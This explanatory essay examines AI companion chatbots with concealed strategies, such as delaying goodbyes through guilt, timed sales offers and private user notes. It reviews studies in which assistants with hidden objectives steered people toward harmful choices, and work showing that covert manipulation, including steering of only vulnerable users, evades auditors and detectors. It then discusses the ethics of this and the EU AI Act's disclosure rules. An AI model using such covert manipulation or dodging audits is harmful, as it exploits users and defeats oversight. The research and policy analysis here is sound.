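The second experiment also found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of earlier conversation, so the hook works even on people who barely know the chatbot. Guilt may depend more on closeness. De Freitas and colleagues had expected it to play little part in a single short chat, because people usually feel guilty towards those they are close to. A user who has talked to Mira every night since a divorce could react quite differently to "I'll just sit here by myself, then" than someone who met Jessie 15 minutes ago.

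Readers judged all five replies more manipulative than the neutral one, but objected mainly to the needy or forceful ones (last column of the table). The hook, which kept people longest, made them no more inclined to quit the app, complain about it or sue. An operator that looked only at its engagement and cancellation figures would therefore choose the hook.

The paper's abstract reports 3,300 nationally representative American adults, but the three final samples total 3,458, and the paper describes only the second and third as representative. This hardly affects the results, which were consistent across samples.

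Curiosity seems to do less to keep people in a chat when they suspect manipulation. According to the announcement for a talk by De Freitas in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a Harvard webinar series, "perceived manipulative intent suppresses curiosity-driven engagement". The announcement gives no figures and the 2025 paper does not contain the result, so its size is unknown. If the result holds up, it is the most direct evidence that concealment itself helps keep people in the chat.

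### Assistants with hidden incentives

Delaying a goodbye takes a minute or two of the user's time. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether a hidden goal can also change what people choose. Its 233 participants worked through invented scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that did not exist and products designed to create dependence. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

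Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three randomly assigned AI assistants, and rated them again. The first assistant simply tried to help. The second had a hidden objective and instructions to influence the participant covertly. The third also had a hidden objective, and a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful emotional reaction |
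|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives slightly different ones for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden objective, but the difference between the assistants is large either way. People also switched to the best option less often when the assistant was working against them. In the purchase scenarios, they did so in 31.7% of cases with the helpful assistant and about 5% with either of the others.

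Giving the assistant psychological tactics as well as a goal did not increase the number of harmful choices, so an operator would not need to supply tactics to get results like these. The assistant that had the tactics seldom used guilt, which appeared in 5.1% of its replies about emotional problems. Its most common method in those replies, at 45.8%, was to make the participant feel good, which a user looking out for reproaches might miss.

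Few participants appeared to notice the steering. More than three quarters of those who talked to a manipulative assistant rated it as helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of people with the second assistant and 28.9% of people with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Fewer than 10% did in the emotional scenarios, which are the kind of conversation that companion chatbots specialise in. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

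The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. On the other hand, the study excluded anyone whose health made them vulnerable to distress, and some companion users would fall into that group. A more basic limitation is that the assistants differed in their incentives as well as in what they hid. No participant had an assistant that disclosed its incentive and then pushed a harmful product. The study therefore shows that an assistant with a hidden harmful incentive can sway people's choices, but not how much of that effect would remain if the incentive were disclosed.

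### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

Political opinions seem harder to shift in secret. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion had little effect on political views.

Chatbots can be effective at political persuasion in general, even though the covert effect was small. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations about British political issues were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages by the same models. A month after one of the paper's experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

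A small effect from covert persuasion may reflect how little argument people heard, as well as the secrecy. A chatbot that argues openly can spend a whole conversation on one policy, while a covert one has to wait for the subject to come up and then avoid giving itself away. The study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla therefore does not establish that secrecy makes persuasion weak, or that companion users have little to fear from hidden agendas.

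Covert persuasion had little effect, at least over eight weeks. This result counts against the common fear that a chatbot could reshape someone's politics unnoticed by adding a little bias to everyday conversations.

### Why a goodbye is easier to change than an opinion

People can stay a little longer without changing their minds about leaving. Most of those who wrote back to Jessie still intended to leave and said so. Jessie's reply only had to get them to do one more thing first, and the researchers measured the effect within minutes.

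People choosing between unfamiliar products may have no prior opinion about them. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, participants learned about their options partly from the assistant that was steering them, and they had nobody else to ask. They kept a good first choice more often in the emotional scenarios (29.9% of cases) than in the purchase scenarios (12.6%), perhaps because people have their own ideas about how to deal with a quarrel.

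Political views are harder to change. Someone who has opposed a tax for years has reasons for doing so, and often friends who agree. Over eight weeks, they also read the news and talk to other people, which can undo the effect of a chatbot's passing remarks. A covert persuader has to be subtle to stay covert, and arguments that nobody notices may not be very persuasive.

A chatbot's effect on people's attitudes may not predict its effect on their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured political behaviour as well as attitudes, and found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on behaviour too. It also tested whether the two effects are correlated. If they are only weakly correlated, a small shift in opinion is poor evidence that a chatbot cannot get people to act.

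For Mira's user, the evidence is strongest for line (b), the unfinished topic at bedtime. It also gives some reason to worry about line (d), because the user has to decide quickly on a payday offer for a product that Mira describes. But these studies didn't involve payday timing or notes about what a particular person responds to, and they didn't test whether a long-standing companion can do what a covert chatbot failed to do in eight weeks. A trusted friend's opinion may well count for more than a chatbot's, and a companion that talks to someone every day has many more chances to raise a subject.

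### Why the steering is hard to detect

The researchers who audited goodbyes knew where to look, and they found what they were looking for in more than a third of the replies from five apps. Auditing is much harder when the auditor doesn't know what a chatbot's strategy is or when it will appear. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) studies this problem for "hidden intentions", meaning covert agendas in a model's replies that can steer what people believe or do. It distinguishes ten kinds, including emotional manipulation, undisclosed product promotion and telling users what they already believe.

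They first wrote prompts likely to bring out each kind and tried them on three models per kind. Every model produced at least one example, but not for every prompt or on every run. An auditor could ask a question, get a harmless reply, and miss what the next user would see.

Srivastav and colleagues tested detection on replies they already knew to be manipulative or normal. They instructed two small models to show a particular behaviour when a certain topic or context came up and to answer normally otherwise, then collected replies to 4,000 prompts. They made the manipulation obvious and confined it to single replies, so real cases should be harder to detect.

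The researchers trained programs to recognise the behaviour, but these often failed when it appeared in a new context. For several kinds of the behaviour, the programs' F1 score fell below 0.15. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The programs also flagged harmless replies that resembled manipulative ones in style. Language models used as judges could take more context into account, but they also became unreliable outside controlled conditions. Using larger models, or models that reason before answering, did not solve the problem.

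Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. When manipulation is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms:

share of alarms that are correct = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of manipulative replies (*h* = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.05). If 37% of all replies are manipulative (*p* = 0.37), as in the replies to users' goodbyes, 91% of its alarms are correct. If 1% are manipulative, only 15% of its alarms are correct, and an auditor with 100,000 replies would have to read 5,850 flagged ones to find 900 real cases. For 90% of alarms to be correct at that 1% rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless reply in a thousand.

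A strategy may also target particular people. Srivastav and colleagues cite Williams et al. (2025), who found that a model can respond properly to most users while subtly steering those who seem vulnerable. An auditor who sends calm, confident test messages would see nothing wrong. Line (d) in Mira's file would be even harder to catch, since it affects one person on one evening of the week.

Users have the opposite problem, because they are present at the right moment but see only their own conversation. Mira's user may well notice that she always has something to add at bedtime. But that user would need other users' transcripts to find out whether she does this to everyone, or does it more to people who feel guilty.

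### Showing what a chatbot does and showing what its operator wanted

Even a perfect detector would show only how a chatbot behaves, not why. De Freitas and colleagues sometimes go further and write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but their open questions include how the behaviour arises and whether designers know how common it is.

The manipulative replies could have causes other than a written instruction like line (b) or a training reward for replies that people answer. The model may have picked up the habit from human writing, in which people who like each other say "Leaving already?" The characters' design could also explain it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of them written by members of the public, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend would naturally object to a goodbye. This explanation fits Replika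 less well, because its users talk to a single companion that the company designed, and 31% of its replies were still manipulative.

Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between apps reflect design choices, even where no designer chose the specific behaviour. Flourish partly supports this argument, since it shows that an operator can offer a companion that does not use manipulative goodbyes. But Flourish also has a different purpose from the other apps and sold no premium extras at the time of the study, so it is unclear which decision made the difference. Chai has rewarded replies that keep users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. That reward may not encourage manipulative goodbyes, or Chai may have changed its system since 2023.

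The term "hidden intentions" can mislead here too. Srivastav and colleagues apply it to patterns in a model's replies, including patterns that emerge from training and that nobody intended. In one of their examples of emotional manipulation, xAI's Grok 3 replied to someone who felt bad about ordering a large pizza by describing them as "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". The reply is cruel, but it isn't evidence that xAI or anyone else was pursuing a goal.

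Evidence of intention has to come from outside the chatbot's replies. It could be a written instruction, such as xAI's order that Ani be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", a training reward for getting users to stay after they say goodbye, or an internal test in which the operator compared several farewells and kept the one that held people longest. If an operator learned from its own data or a published audit that its companion pressures people when they try to leave, and left the behaviour in place, that would not prove that anyone designed it, but the operator could no longer call it an accident.

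## When is it wrong for a companion to conceal its plan?

An operator can deliberately design and hide a strategy without doing anything wrong. Thriller writers, for example, hide their plans for keeping people reading, and readers are glad they do. Critics of concealed plans therefore have to explain why a companion is different. Some argue that a hidden plan manipulates the user, and others that it betrays the user's trust. They disagree about whether telling the user would solve the problem.

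### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, in contrast to persuasion and coercion, which are open. A car dealership's manager who wants her sales staff to work late can persuade them by pointing out that they would earn more commission or by offering overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening to fire them. Coerced staff have no acceptable alternative, but they know why they gave in, whereas manipulated people do not fully know why they acted and may mistake someone else's reasons for their own.

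Hidden influence can be manipulative even when it is well meant. Suppose someone loves martinis but ought not to drink. One group of friends openly parades martinis in front of them. Another group, hoping to help, quietly shares articles about the calories in alcohol where this person will see them. According to Susser and colleagues, only the second group manipulates, even though the person agrees with its aim. The person can see that the first group is trying to influence them and take that into account. By the same reasoning, Mira would be manipulating her user if she secretly steered them towards phoning their sister more often. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for example to stop a kidnapper, but they think it always does some harm.

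Nobody knows everything that influences them, so the definition needs a limit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues say it need not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping smokers would take up drinking instead. An influence is hidden in the relevant sense when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on.

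When a friend says "you never told me what your sister said," we assume the friend wants to know. Mira's user knows that Mira is software and may suspect that its operator likes long conversations, but is unlikely to guess that Mira has a standing instruction to bring up an unfinished topic at every goodbye.

Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber's app urged drivers who tried to log off to keep driving, for instance by telling them that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings total. The researchers judge this pressure not to be manipulative, because it was neither hidden nor closely targeted. It would become worrying if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver had bills to pay. Mira's payday offer, line (d), uses the same kind of timing, but waits for money to arrive. Her goodbye instruction, line (b), looks more like Uber's ordinary notification. But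 drivers know that the notification comes from Uber, whereas Mira's user mistakes the operator's wish to keep them talking for curiosity on Mira's part.

On this account, the hiding has to be intentional to count as manipulation. If training had produced Mira's goodbye habit by accident, the habit would not count, however well it worked.

### Guilt in plain sight

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. He uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she cancels. He seems to have manipulated her, although she could see exactly what he was doing. Susser and colleagues reject such examples. They would say that he coerced her if she could not resist, and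 that she acted on a bad reason if she could.

Klenk also objects that their definition misplaces responsibility. If manipulation has to stay hidden, it no longer counts as manipulation once the target sees through it, and a target who could have seen through it seems partly to blame. Policymakers might conclude that the public needs more education, when the fault lies with the manipulator. The objection has less force against the broader idea of "manipulative practices" in *Online Manipulation*, which covers strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. Such strategies are still unacceptable when one user sees through them.

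Klenk defines manipulative action as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person a reason for it. Klenk first called this carelessness but, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

We can apply the definition by asking what the manipulator would have done if the method didn't show people a reason to act. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them even without showing such a reason, because they bring people back to the app.

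Chai's early reward model is close to a pure case of indifference, because it did not account for whether the user had any reason to write back. Mira's "I'll just sit here by myself, then" would also count as indifference if her operator used it because it works, even though the reproach is obvious.

This account's weakness is its breadth. Klenk accepts that it covers many commercial dealings, as well as parents who get small children to behave without explaining why. He therefore treats "manipulation" as a neutral term and leaves open when it is wrong. Cliffhangers at the ends of chapters might well count as manipulative, but few readers want novelists to stop using them.

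### What disclosure would change

Suppose Mira's operator puts a notice above the chat: "Mira raises new topics when you say goodbye, because longer conversations help us make money." If manipulation is hidden influence, users who have read and understood this are no longer being manipulated. They may still stay out of curiosity, but they decide knowing the operator's motive. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not give them that knowledge.

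If manipulation is indifference to the user's reasons, the notice changes little. The operator still chooses the sentence because it works, and would choose it even if the user had good reason to go to bed. To stop manipulating the user, the operator would have to change what Mira does.

The two accounts differ less over a companion than over Janice, whose father really is worried. Mira's user can see the reproach but not the note about guilt that may have prompted it, and nobody is actually sitting alone. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes De Freitas's argument that companions seem to need care as well as give it, so users can come to feel responsible for them. Users may still feel guilty even if an operator reminds them that the software feels nothing, just as people cry over film characters they know are invented.

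### Confidences and loyalty

The argument from loyalty does not depend on any particular definition of manipulation. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to be loyal to those who rely on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the legal scholar Jack Balkin developed the idea of an "information fiduciary", which applies such duties to companies that hold people's data. Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) bases the duty on how dependent on these companies, and vulnerable to them, people have become.

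Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, set out three conditions for a duty of loyalty: the company has invited people's trust, it controls their data and what they experience through its product, and they have exposed their vulnerabilities, trusting that they will not be harmed. A companion meets these conditions more clearly than a search engine does. Noé Campo's site, for example, invited trust by promising users privacy. In a study that HBS AI Institute cites, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

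Loyalty can mean obedience, as when a lawyer follows a client's unwise instructions. It can also mean serving someone's best interests, as when a trustee refuses to spend a teenager's inheritance on a sports car. Richards and Hartzog choose the second meaning for digital products, because companies have far more knowledge and power than their users. Under this duty, an operator could not design its product or use people's data in ways that conflict with users' interests, and publishing a notice would not release it from the duty. Richards and Hartzog object that American companies now invite customers to trust them while telling regulators that they deal with those customers at arm's length.

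This standard has an awkward consequence for companions, because a concealed plan can have a loyal motive. For example, an operator might decide that its user would be better off with more human friends and have Mira steer them that way without saying so.

In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) applies the concern about trust to conversational AI. The dilemma arises when users trust a chatbot that seems supportive but pursues goals that conflict with their own. The harms Erickson lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

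In an earlier paper, *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025), Erickson illustrates the advertising by prompting ChatGPT to advise an imaginary user with symptoms of depression and to work products into the advice. One reply recommended a Pepsi, another an antidepressant and a third vodka. Erickson staged these replies to show what could happen, so they are not evidence that chatbots do this to real users. In a milder example, the reply ended with a separate line advertising mattresses, which a reader could easily recognise as an advertisement. Erickson argues that if companies cannot keep advertising distinct from ordinary replies, that may be a reason to keep it out of replies altogether.

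Line (d) has the same problem. A banner promoting the voice feature would be an ordinary advertisement, but from Mira the promotion sounds like a friend's suggestion. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) compares chatbots to trained salespeople, but customers in a shop can usually tell whom the salesperson works for.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that a duty of loyalty would do much good. Their article *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* and its online summary, *Symposium*, concentrate on Facebook. The company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who often profit from things that are bad for users, and its paying customers are advertisers. Unlike a doctor, Facebook does not need intimate information to provide its service. Patients also understand and approve the main terms of their care, while surveys suggested that over two thirds of Facebook's users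 did not know it classified their interests and traits. Khan and Pozen predict that the information fiduciary model "could cure at most a small fraction of the problems" with online platforms, in a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021).

Some of these points apply to companions better than others. Companion users often pay, which gives the operator some reason to serve them, and Mira cannot discuss a divorce without information about it. But the objection about consent applies in full, because users cannot approve terms kept in a hidden file. The conflict with shareholders also remains, although companies must follow product safety rules even though those cost shareholders money too.

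Daniel Solove, who had proposed a similar idea before Balkin, replied on his blog TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally". He wanted lawmakers to adapt ideas from fiduciary law rather than apply that law directly. Khan and Pozen's larger worry is that talk of loyalty will distract lawmakers from the companies' power and business models. That is a reason to doubt a particular law, but it does not undermine the moral claim that a company which asks for someone's confidences as a friend should not secretly use them against that person.

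### What secrecy is good for

A companion that hid nothing would be dull and sometimes unkind. Fiction is the clearest example. Mira's past stays secret for the user's enjoyment, like the ending of a detective novel. In role-playing games, too, one player prepares the plot and hides it from the others.

People also leave most of their kind intentions unsaid. Someone who calls a bereaved friend to talk about football does not explain that the football is meant as a distraction, because explaining it would ruin the distraction. If Mira's file contains a note to ask about the user's job interview on Tuesday, the question would feel much less warm to a user who had read the note on Monday.

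A helper may also have guesses that are better kept private. After a month of conversations, it might naturally wonder whether someone drinks too much, or whether their marriage was unhappy long before the divorce. Such guesses are often wrong, and a helper who keeps them private can drop them without hurting anyone. A lonely person who read "possibly drinks too much" in the helper's notes would take it as a verdict. If operators had to show users every note, they might also stop keeping notes and rely on patterns inside the model, which are harder to read.

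These are good reasons to hide the content of particular notes, but not to hide that the notes exist or what the operator uses them for. The football conversation works even though everybody knows friends try to cheer each other up.

### Agreeing not to know

People can consent to a secret without knowing what it is. Volunteers in a blinded drug trial do not know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. Their consent is still meaningful because they know the possibilities, the risks of each and the reason for the secrecy, and they can leave. Their consent would not cover a third substance that the researchers secretly gave some of them.

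A companion's user can agree in much the same way. The statement "Mira has secrets in her past, and you will discover them as you get to know her" covers line (a) but not the payday offer, although Mira is keeping that secret too. "Expect surprises" would be too vague to cover anything. Users need to know what kind of thing the operator is hiding, how it could affect them, and how to stop.

Users also need to be able to change their minds. Carlos may have agreed to a romantic role-play with Ani, xAI's jealous companion, but by the time Ani swore at him, he was trying to leave that part of the story. An operator that relies on users' consent to a fiction has to let them end it without an emotional outburst from the character.

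To test consent, it is better to ask what users could reasonably have expected when they agreed than whether they mind once they learn the secret. Someone who is very attached to a companion may forgive almost anything, and someone else may hate a plot twist that they had fairly agreed to.

### What therapists keep to themselves

American patients can generally ask to read their therapist's treatment plan, so therapists' private notes are a limited precedent for operators who could cite them to justify concealing a companion's plan. Under the federal health privacy law HIPAA, patients can generally read their medical records but have no right to see "psychotherapy notes", which are a therapist's own notes on what was said in a session, kept apart from the rest of the record. A therapist can keep a hunch private in these notes, but the exception does not cover summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms,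 progress or treatment plan.

Mira's user cannot read the plan either. The notes also differ in purpose, because a therapist writes them to help with treatment. A therapist who used them to sell extra sessions on payday would be abusing the relationship.

Patients seem to cope well with reading their doctors' notes. In *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes*, Delbanco, Walker and colleagues (2012) studied 105 American primary care doctors who let patients read their visit notes online. Among patients who had opened a note and answered the survey, 77% to 87% across the three sites said the notes helped them feel more in control of their care, while 1% to 8% said the notes had confused, worried or offended them. Depending on the site, 3% to 36% of doctors said they had changed what they wrote.

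Those were ordinary medical notes, and remarks about someone's character may hurt more. Cromer and colleagues (2017), in *Trust in Mental Health Clinicians Among Patients Who Access Clinical Notes Online*, interviewed 28 patients receiving mental health care from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Notes that matched what had happened in the appointment and treated the patient as an individual could strengthen the patient's trust in the clinician, while notes that did not match the appointment could damage it.

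The note "Lonely since a divorce" would probably not surprise Mira's user, who had talked about both, but "Responds to guilt" would, because Mira had never mentioned it. An operator that expected users to read its notes might write them differently, as some of the doctors did.

### Sorting Mira's file

These arguments suggest a dividing line between hidden aims that stay inside the story and those that affect the user's time, money, data or relationships. The table applies the three arguments to each line of Mira's file.

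| Line | Is it hidden influence? | Is it indifferent to the user's reasons? | Is it disloyal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Mira's secret past | No, if the user expects secrets | Perhaps, but harmlessly | No |
| (b) Unfinished topic at goodbye | Yes, until the user knows why she does it | Yes, even after disclosure | Yes, if the user would be better off leaving |
| (c) "Lonely", "responds to guilt" | Not until the product uses it | Not until the product uses it | Yes, if the product uses it against the user |
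| (d) Payday offer | Yes, and aimed at one person | Yes, if the operator chose Friday only because it sells | Yes |

Only line (a) stays inside the story. Even so, Mira's secret may keep the user talking until midnight, because good stories take up time. The writer's reason for including the secret is what matters, and Klenk's test helps to identify it. If the writer would have left the secret out had it not lengthened conversations, it is there for the operator's benefit.

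It also helps to ask what would be lost by telling the user. Revealing line (a) would spoil something the user wanted, while revealing line (d) would mainly spoil the operator's sale.

Some hidden plans affect users outside the story and are still good, such as an instruction to give out a crisis number. But the operator cannot defend keeping these plans secret as part of the entertainment, so it should at least tell users what such plans are for.

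Whether a plan is also exploitative depends on whom it serves. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines relationship-based deceptive patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to make them serve the product's interests instead of their own. Line (b) fits this definition. A notice would make the operator more honest about the instruction, but Mira would still use the user's good manners and affection to keep them up, so a loyal operator would delete it.

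Line (c) is the hardest to judge because it includes no aim. The operator might have recorded "responds to guilt" to protect the user, so that Mira would never reproach them. The note is more likely to do harm when it appears beside an instruction to delay goodbyes. The user could not tell from the note alone whether it would protect or harm them.

The operator might defend line (d) as considerate, since an offer on Thursday would reach someone who had no money to spend. If that were the real reason, the operator could tell users, "We waited until you had been paid," but few users would find that considerate.

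The dividing line doesn't settle cases where nobody had an aim. In *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, Klenk warns that generative AI makes it more likely that people who mean no harm will manipulate others unwittingly. If Mira learned to delay goodbyes from training alone, her operator conceals something only once it knows about the habit and doesn't disclose it.

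## What does the EU AI Act require companions to disclose?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not what the AI has been set up to achieve. An operator can therefore comply with the Act's main transparency rule while hiding the companion's goals, strategies and notes on the user. The Act also requires a notice when software reads emotions from someone's voice or body, and it bans manipulation that is likely to cause serious harm.

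The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2, 2025, and the transparency duties in Article 50 since August 2, 2026. The fullest explanation of Article 50 is in the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 20, 2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow the guidelines until it does.

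### Who must tell users, and when

Article 50(1) places the duty on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. For a companion, this is normally the operator. Mira's operator would be the provider even if it rented the language model from another company, because it built Mira and sells her under its own brand. The duty applies to any provider that offers its app in the EU, wherever the provider is based and whether the app is free or paid. On platforms where users write the characters, the duty stays with the company that runs the platform.

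The Commission names AI companions among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. The duty applies even when the user didn't start the conversation, such as when Mira sends a message on a Friday evening. The Commission suggests putting a label at the top of emails written by an AI.

Users must receive the information by the time of their first interaction. The Commission considers a single prominent notice enough in most cases, but says periodic reminders "are likely to be necessary" in riskier situations. It gives AI companions as its example of products to which people may become emotionally attached, and also mentions children, people in distress and people at risk of addiction-like behaviour. It does not specify how often the reminders should appear, but warns that people stop noticing notices they see too often.

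The reminders have a weaker legal basis than the first notice. Article 50 requires the notice by the first interaction, while the reminders come from the Commission's interpretation of the article. An operator that showed one clear notice and no reminders could argue in court that it had complied with the Act.

The Commission also expects the system to identify itself as an AI whenever a user asks about its nature or seems confused about it. Mira can have an invented childhood and secret, but she has to say she is an AI if her user sincerely asks whether she is human.

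### What the notice must contain

The notice only has to tell users that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission writes that users must be "explicitly informed about the artificial, non-human nature of the interacting counterpart". Operators can choose its form, such as an opening message, a permanent badge or a spoken announcement. If children may use the app, they must be able to understand the notice too.

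The Commission lists several disclosure methods that are not enough by themselves, including a sentence in the terms and conditions and an invisible watermark. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too ambiguous, and "Services on this website use AI" is too general. "This system uses LLMs" (large language models) is also insufficient, because it doesn't explain what the technology means for the user.

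The Commission's own words could be used to argue that Article 50(1) covers Mira's instructions. The Commission says the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what the system tells them. It also wants operators to avoid "any risks of deception or manipulation" throughout the interaction. A user who knows that Mira is software, but not that her operator has scheduled a sales pitch for Friday, cannot easily judge how far to trust her recommendation.

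But these passages do not go far enough to support the argument. They explain why people need to know that they are dealing with an AI and how to tell them so effectively. Article 50(1) itself requires disclosure of only that fact. The Commission also points out that consumer and data protection law may require other information, "not specific to the AI origin of the interaction", which would be odd to add if Article 50(1) already required that information.

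The Commission says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should also disclose the person on whose behalf they are acting. Mira arguably acts for her operator when she offers the voice feature, but the Commission seems to have in mind agents that a user sends to deal with strangers. Even if this applied to Mira, her user would only learn the company's name, which they could already find in the app store.

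### When it is obvious that the other party is an AI

A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. Companion operators might expect this exception to cover them, since people who install a companion app generally know that the companion is an AI.

The Commission reads the exception narrowly. An average member of the audience must have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with an AI, and the audience includes everyone likely to use the product as well as its intended users. The provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public can use the product, including children or people who know little about AI. It is also not enough that people have heard of chatbots, because they may still fail to recognise one. A human-looking profile picture or a natural voice makes the AI less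 obvious, and many companions have both.

One of the Commission's examples of an obvious case, a character in a single-player video game, is close to a companion. The game makes clear that no other human can take part. Even then, it must be obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones, that the character is an AI. An operator could try to present its companion as that kind of game, especially if the product consists mainly of interactive stories. But Mira's user sees something that looks like a messaging app, where another person could easily be typing, so Mira's operator has to give the notice. Lifelike robot pets do not qualify for the exception either.

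### A perfect notice and an unchanged file

Suppose Mira's operator follows all this advice. Before the first message, the user reads, "Mira is an AI. You are not talking to a human." An "AI" badge stays beside her name, a reminder appears every evening, and Mira answers truthfully when the user asks whether she is a person.

The operator would not have to change Mira's file or show the user any of its four lines. The notice is about Mira, so it would not disclose the notes about the user in line (c). The Friday offer in line (d) would still arrive, with an AI badge beside it.

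Article 50(1) would require an honest answer if the user asked Mira, "Are you an AI?", but not if they asked, "Are you trying to keep me here?", because the second question is about Mira's purpose. A false answer might still breach other parts of the law, and the Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful in other respects.

### Emotions in a voice and emotions in a text

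Article 50(3) requires the "deployer" of an emotion recognition system to tell people when it exposes them to that system. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and a company that both builds and runs a companion would probably be both provider and deployer. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data.

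Whether this covers a companion depends on what counts as biometric data. For the details, the July guidelines refer to the Commission's separate guidelines on high-risk AI, published as a draft in May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the draft treats voice, keystrokes, click patterns, eye tracking and heartbeats as biometric. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), which summarizes the Commission's earlier guidelines on Article 5, says that an inference from keystrokes is based on biometric data but an inference from written text is not.

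Whether the same conclusion about Mira's user requires a notice therefore depends on how the software reached it. Article 50(3) applies if the operator has set up the software to infer guilt from a shaky voice or from how long the user pauses while typing, but not if the software infers it from the typed words "I feel awful for leaving". A voice companion that converts speech to text and passes only the words to the model would presumably fall outside the rule as well.

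Newer voice models can process sound directly and may respond to a sad tone even though nobody set them up to detect sadness. Their operators could argue that the system's purpose is not to recognise emotions, but that would be hard to defend for a companion advertised as noticing how its user feels. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that, under the draft, operators also cannot escape the rule by calling an "angry emotion" an "angry attitude".

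Where the rule applies, the notice can be very short. The deployer must say that an emotion recognition system is operating, but the Commission confirms that the Act does not require it to explain why. In one of the Commission's examples, a message before a computer game starts tells players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. A similar message in Mira's app would not mention what the operator does with a sad voice.

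Article 50(3) probably doesn't cover line (c). Its rule on emotion recognition applies to emotions or intentions inferred from biometric data. "Lonely since a divorce" was inferred from messages Mira's user typed, and "responds to guilt" describes a lasting trait rather than an emotion or intention.

Emotion recognition also makes a system "high-risk", unless the Act bans it, as it generally does in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems must meet further requirements, such as risk management and human oversight. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that the EU has postponed these requirements until December 2, 2027 for systems based on biometrics. The notice under Article 50(3), however, has been compulsory since August 2026.

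### What counts as prohibited manipulation

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI rather than requiring disclosure, but two of its bans could apply to a companion's concealed plan. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

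The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain these conditions in detail. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, but they are not binding either. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

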